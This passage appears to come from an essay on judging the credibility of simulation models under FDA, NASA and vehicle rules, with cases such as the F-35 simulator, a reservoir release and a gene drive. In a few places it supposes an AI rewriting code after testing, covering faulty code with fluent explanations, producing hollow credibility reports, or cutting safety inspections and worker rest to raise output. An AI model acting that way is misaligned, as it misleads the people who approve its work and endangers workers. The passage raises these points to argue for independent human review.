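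No dam has a record of 1,500 great storms, so a dam's owner has to combine weaker kinds of evidence, such as measurements of the gates and comparisons with other catchments, and add a safety margin. The standards are mainly procedures for deciding how much of each is enough.

### From a question to a verdict

ASME published the best-known version of the rule in 2018 as V&V 40, a standard for models of medical devices. A 2024 webinar by the US Food and Drug Administration, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, illustrates the steps with a metal implant that might crack. If the implant is a stent, the artery squeezes it at every heartbeat, about 370 million times in ten years.

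The engineers first state the question, which must be about the device rather than the model. A usable question is whether the stent resists fatigue fracture under the worst squeezing anyone expects; "Is the stent safe?" is too broad. They then describe the context of use, which here is combining simulations with laboratory fatigue tests to estimate a safety factor, the load the metal can endure divided by the load it will experience.

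Next, the engineers assess the risk, which depends on consequence and influence. The consequence is the harm a wrong answer would do, however they arrived at it. It is high here because a broken stent can kill. The influence is how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with other evidence. It would be high if the simulation were the only evidence, but the laboratory tests lower it. A high consequence and a low influence might together give a medium risk.

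The engineers set credibility goals based on the risk before they gather any evidence. For each aspect of the validation, they write down several levels of rigour and choose one. For example, the comparison tests might use a single stent, several stents, or enough for a statistical analysis, and a medium risk could justify the middle level. The engineers then verify the code, estimate the numerical error and compare the simulator with measurements.

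Finally, somebody has to judge whether the evidence is adequate, and V&V 40 has no formula for this. As with the reservoir's predicted peaks, the judgment depends on the predicted result as well as the size of the errors. Suppose the comparisons show that the true load can be up to 10% higher than the simulator predicts. If the predicted safety factor is 1.5, the true factor is at least 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36. If the predicted factor is 1.05, the true factor could be about 0.95, and the stent might break.

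Slides on the IMAG wiki, a US site for biomedical modellers, recommend giving the simulator a smaller role if the engineers can't meet their goals. ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) works through such a role for the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shinbone. The simulator only identifies the size of tray most likely to fail, and a laboratory then tests that size. Picking the wrong size could still do harm, because the weakest tray would go untested. But errors in predicting how long a tray lasts matter much less, as long as the simulator ranks the sizes correctly.

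### What the rules require

V&V 40 assumes that engineers can validate a model with controlled laboratory tests, which is often impossible for a model of a living patient. The FDA's November 2023 guidance therefore lists eight kinds of evidence, including calibration results, animal and clinical data, and comparisons of a set of simulated patients with a real population. The guidance covers models built on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes pure machine-learning models. For models that combine the two, it recommends assessing each part separately as far as possible. An FDA official said that a company could in theory get a device in the highest risk class approved on simulations alone, but that it would be hard.

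FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers drugs, proposes a similar procedure for learned models, with seven steps and two invented examples. In the first example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so all participants in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. An AI now picks out participants at low risk of the reaction, who may go home. Because the AI alone decides and a mistake could kill, its risk is high. In the second, an AI checks photographs of drug vials for the right fill level. A wrong volume could also have serious consequences, but staff separately measure a sample from every batch, so the AI has less influence and its risk is medium.

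The sampling reduces the risk without making the AI more accurate. It would reveal a machine that underfills every vial, but would probably miss an isolated bad vial.

The draft is not binding, and FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* listed no final version as of October 2026. The list does include a related international text, ICH M15 on model-informed drug development, which became final in June. CMAC's *Stage 3*, guidance from a British research centre for drug manufacturing, cites M15 as a source for judging a model by its influence on a decision and the consequence of an error.

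NASA's rules for models and simulations go back to the *Columbia* accident, and the current version is the *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). It has 43 mandatory requirements and grades the evidence from 0 (insufficient) to 4, according to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a summary by the software company Validas. A simulator gets the top grade in validation only if all its outputs compare well with data from the real system in full operation. The F-35 simulator described below could hardly reach that grade, because engineers needed it for conditions in which no such data exist.

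A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring vehicles on the road. Their virtual tests must meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News (2026). A parallel text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires track and road tests as well as simulation, so good simulated results are not enough on their own.

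The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) require a manufacturer that relies on virtual tests to show what its simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces measurements, and that its data and algorithms are sound. The manufacturer must also show what training the simulator's users need and that the simulator suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

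| Rules | Who accepts the evidence | A simulator written by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices (final, 2023) | FDA reviewers | Apparently covered if it rests on physics or another known mechanism |
| FDA, AI in drug decisions (draft, 2025) | FDA reviewers | Written for the output of AI models, so ordinary code by an AI fits poorly |
| NASA standard (2024) | A technical authority approves criteria that the project has set | Apparently covered like any other simulator |
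| UN and EU, automated vehicles (2026 and 2022) | National approval authorities, or the manufacturer in countries with self-certification | Apparently covered as a virtual test tool |

The last column is an inference from the scope of each set of rules, which depends on what a simulator is or does, not on who wrote it. A new NASA handbook (2026) comes closest to the subject. It adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models, though "AI models" most naturally refers to learned models.

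It is reasonable to hold AI-written code to the same standard as human-written code, but the same evidence may be weaker when an AI wrote the code, because the AI can explain faulty code as fluently as correct code and can rewrite it after the tests but before the decision. The person who signs off should therefore require a test of the exact version in use and, for important decisions, reviewers who are independent of the AI.

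### The F-35 simulator

The F-35 fighter aircraft shows how demanding such a requirement can be. Before the US Department of Defense could approve full-rate production, pilots had to fly a set of missions in a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says these missions were too complex for real-world tests. A test range cannot confront a pilot with dozens of modern air defences and enemy aircraft at once.

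In August 2020, the F-35 program office found that the simulator did not fully represent what the aircraft can do and could not be used for further testing until engineers fixed it. Under Pentagon rules, a simulator needs accreditation for each particular use, which means an official decision that its results are acceptable for that purpose. Nobody could fly the complete missions to compare with the simulation, so flight data could support only parts of it, such as how the aircraft manoeuvres or what its radar detects. Shephard Media's *Independent technical assessment to recommend fix for F-35 programme* reports that the program office also commissioned an assessment from experts at US universities.

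By April 2022, the production decision was more than ten years behind its original schedule, and GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) attributes the delay largely to the simulator. Pilots completed the 64 simulated trials, according to Aviation Week's *F-35 Program Finishes Long-Delayed Simulated Mission Trials*, and full-rate production began in March 2024, three years and seven months after the program office had found the simulator inadequate.

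The department concluded from the tests that the aircraft's performance and reliability were acceptable. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* found that other problems remained, including late deliveries of engines and aircraft and delays in updating the software. The approval also doesn't prove that the simulator predicts a real battle correctly, because nobody has yet flown the most important missions it simulates. Despite the long delay, GAO recommended in a later report that the program make more use of digital models that developers can test in a simulated environment.

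Refusing to use an inadequate simulator was right, but it gave less protection than it appeared to because the department kept buying aircraft. GAO testified that the department would own a third of all planned F-35s before deciding whether the design was ready. If the final trials had revealed a serious flaw, hundreds of aircraft would have needed repairs. A company could face the same problem with an AI's proposal if it hires staff and orders equipment before validation is finished. A validation requirement works much better when spending increases in step with the evidence.

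### Paperwork and blocked models

Such delays are one reason people object to credibility rules, since a model that could have helped stays unused while its owners fill in forms. Another is that the forms may not show whether the model is accurate enough for the decision. ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation* argues that the ASME and NASA standards assess the process, so a model can comply even if nobody knows its error for the quantity on which the decision depends. ESRD sells simulation software and has an interest in this argument, but NASA's account of an earlier edition of its own standard supports it. Several requirements in that edition obliged engineers only to document what they had done, or to state that they had done nothing.

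That requirement is useful because a manager who reads "nobody has compared this model with tests at this size" can ask for better evidence. The managers who cleared *Columbia* for re-entry had no such statement to read. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, Lenz (2022) quotes FDA's complaint that companies' submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for trusting a model. In *Commenters seek improvements in FDA's computational modeling draft guidance*, Craven (2022) reports that companies generally praised the risk-based approach, although they asked for changes.

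The rule ties evidence to risk, so it also allows less validation for minor uses. Under FDA's draft, the agency may ask for very little information about some low-risk AI models. Requiring the same documentation for every model would misapply the rule and block useful models.

However, ESRD is right about what the file should contain. For the reservoir, the most important entry is how far the simulator has missed the peak level in large storms, followed by how often it has passed a harmful release. What the file contains matters more now that AI can write a complete, well-organised credibility report in minutes, because a report no longer shows that somebody spent weeks on the model. The person who signs should look for results that the AI could not have produced alone, such as a trial on sealed records or a measured release.

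### A production schedule that the factory can reverse

Suppose an AI proposes a new order of jobs for a factory, and the simulator predicts a gain of €2,000 a week. If the prediction is wrong, the factory loses €5,000 in the first week and goes back to the old order. If it is right, the factory gains €100,000 over 50 weeks. By the earlier formula, trying the schedule is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below

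$$\frac{100{,}000}{100{,}000 + 5{,}000} \approx 95\%.$$

Even a poor simulator can justify trying a new production schedule. It can show whether the machines have enough capacity for the new order and which of several schedules to try first. For these purposes, it is enough to compare the simulator with past production records and run a few tests of how it responds to schedule changes. The manager then tries the new schedule on one production line for a week, keeping the old schedule ready and stopping if losses reach a limit agreed in advance. Longer studies of the simulator would probably cost more than this trial.

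The calculation assumes that the factory can undo the change. But an AI can also raise output by postponing a pressure vessel inspection or giving workers too little rest between shifts. A simulator that only tracks parts and machines will show the gain but not the risk of an explosion or injury. For schedules that affect safety, the simulator should only be used to rule out the ones that don't work, and the safety staff should decide on the rest.

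### The reservoir release

At the reservoir, a wrong decision can destroy property and kill people, and the operator cannot make up for a missed release once the storm has arrived. If engineers have measured how much water the lake holds and how fast the gates can pass it, the simulator can calculate how large a release each possible inflow requires. But it cannot determine how large the inflow will be, because this storm is larger than any on record.

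The release of 5 million cubic metres in dry weather is the first real trial, and the start of the actual release can serve as a second. Suppose the operator plans to release 20 million cubic metres over 40 hours and the storm is still a long way off. Ignoring inflows, the lake should be 0.5 m lower after ten hours. If it has fallen by only 0.4 m, the gates are passing less water than the simulator assumes, and the operator still has 30 hours to open another gate. Releasing the water in stages replaces a single decision with several, each made with new evidence and less at stake.

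When the AI proposes to hold back water before a storm outside the validity domain, the operator should use the simulator only to rule the plan out. A predicted overflow is a good reason to reject the plan, but a predicted peak of 99.5 m is not enough to approve it, because the calculation above allows only a 0.2% chance of being wrong. In that case, the operator should follow the dam's written release rules or the judgement of its engineers. Releasing more water is not always safer, because it can flood the towns downstream, so the simulator's river levels also need validation.

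### A public-health measure that nobody can undo

Now suppose that an AI proposes fighting malaria by releasing mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that copies itself so that nearly all offspring inherit it. If $q$ is the share of a population's genes that carry the drive and $c$ the share of normal copies that it converts in mosquitoes with one copy of each kind, the simplest model gives the share in the next generation as

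$$q' = q + c\,q(1-q).$$

With $c = 0.9$, a release that brings the drive to 1% of the genes leads to 99% after ten generations. Real drives can spread more slowly, because they may weaken the mosquitoes or some mosquitoes may carry resistant genes. But if the model is even roughly right, a small open-air trial could have large effects. The possible harm has no obvious upper limit, so the formula for $p$ gives no usable threshold.

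A simulator can rule out a gene drive design if the drive dies out, or resistance stops it from spreading, even under favourable assumptions. Population models can also show which unknown matters most, for example how far mosquitoes travel between villages. They can't determine what will happen to the animals that eat mosquitoes, or whether another carrier of malaria will take over, unless somebody has measured how those species interact.

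The first real trials have to take place in cages, beginning in a laboratory. Researchers can then release modified mosquitoes that lack the drive into the open, where their altered genes die out. The World Health Organization recommends similar stages. These trials can test survival, mating and movement, but not the long-term effect of a drive on a whole region.

Authorities should therefore use the simulator only to rule out release plans. A good result can justify the next contained experiment, but not the release. Delaying the release could also do harm, because malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year and a working drive might save some of them. Authorities should compare the drive with measures they can stop, such as bed nets and vaccines, rather than with doing nothing. If they decide to release it, they will be accepting a risk that no simulation has measured, and the people who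 live in the region should have a say in that decision.
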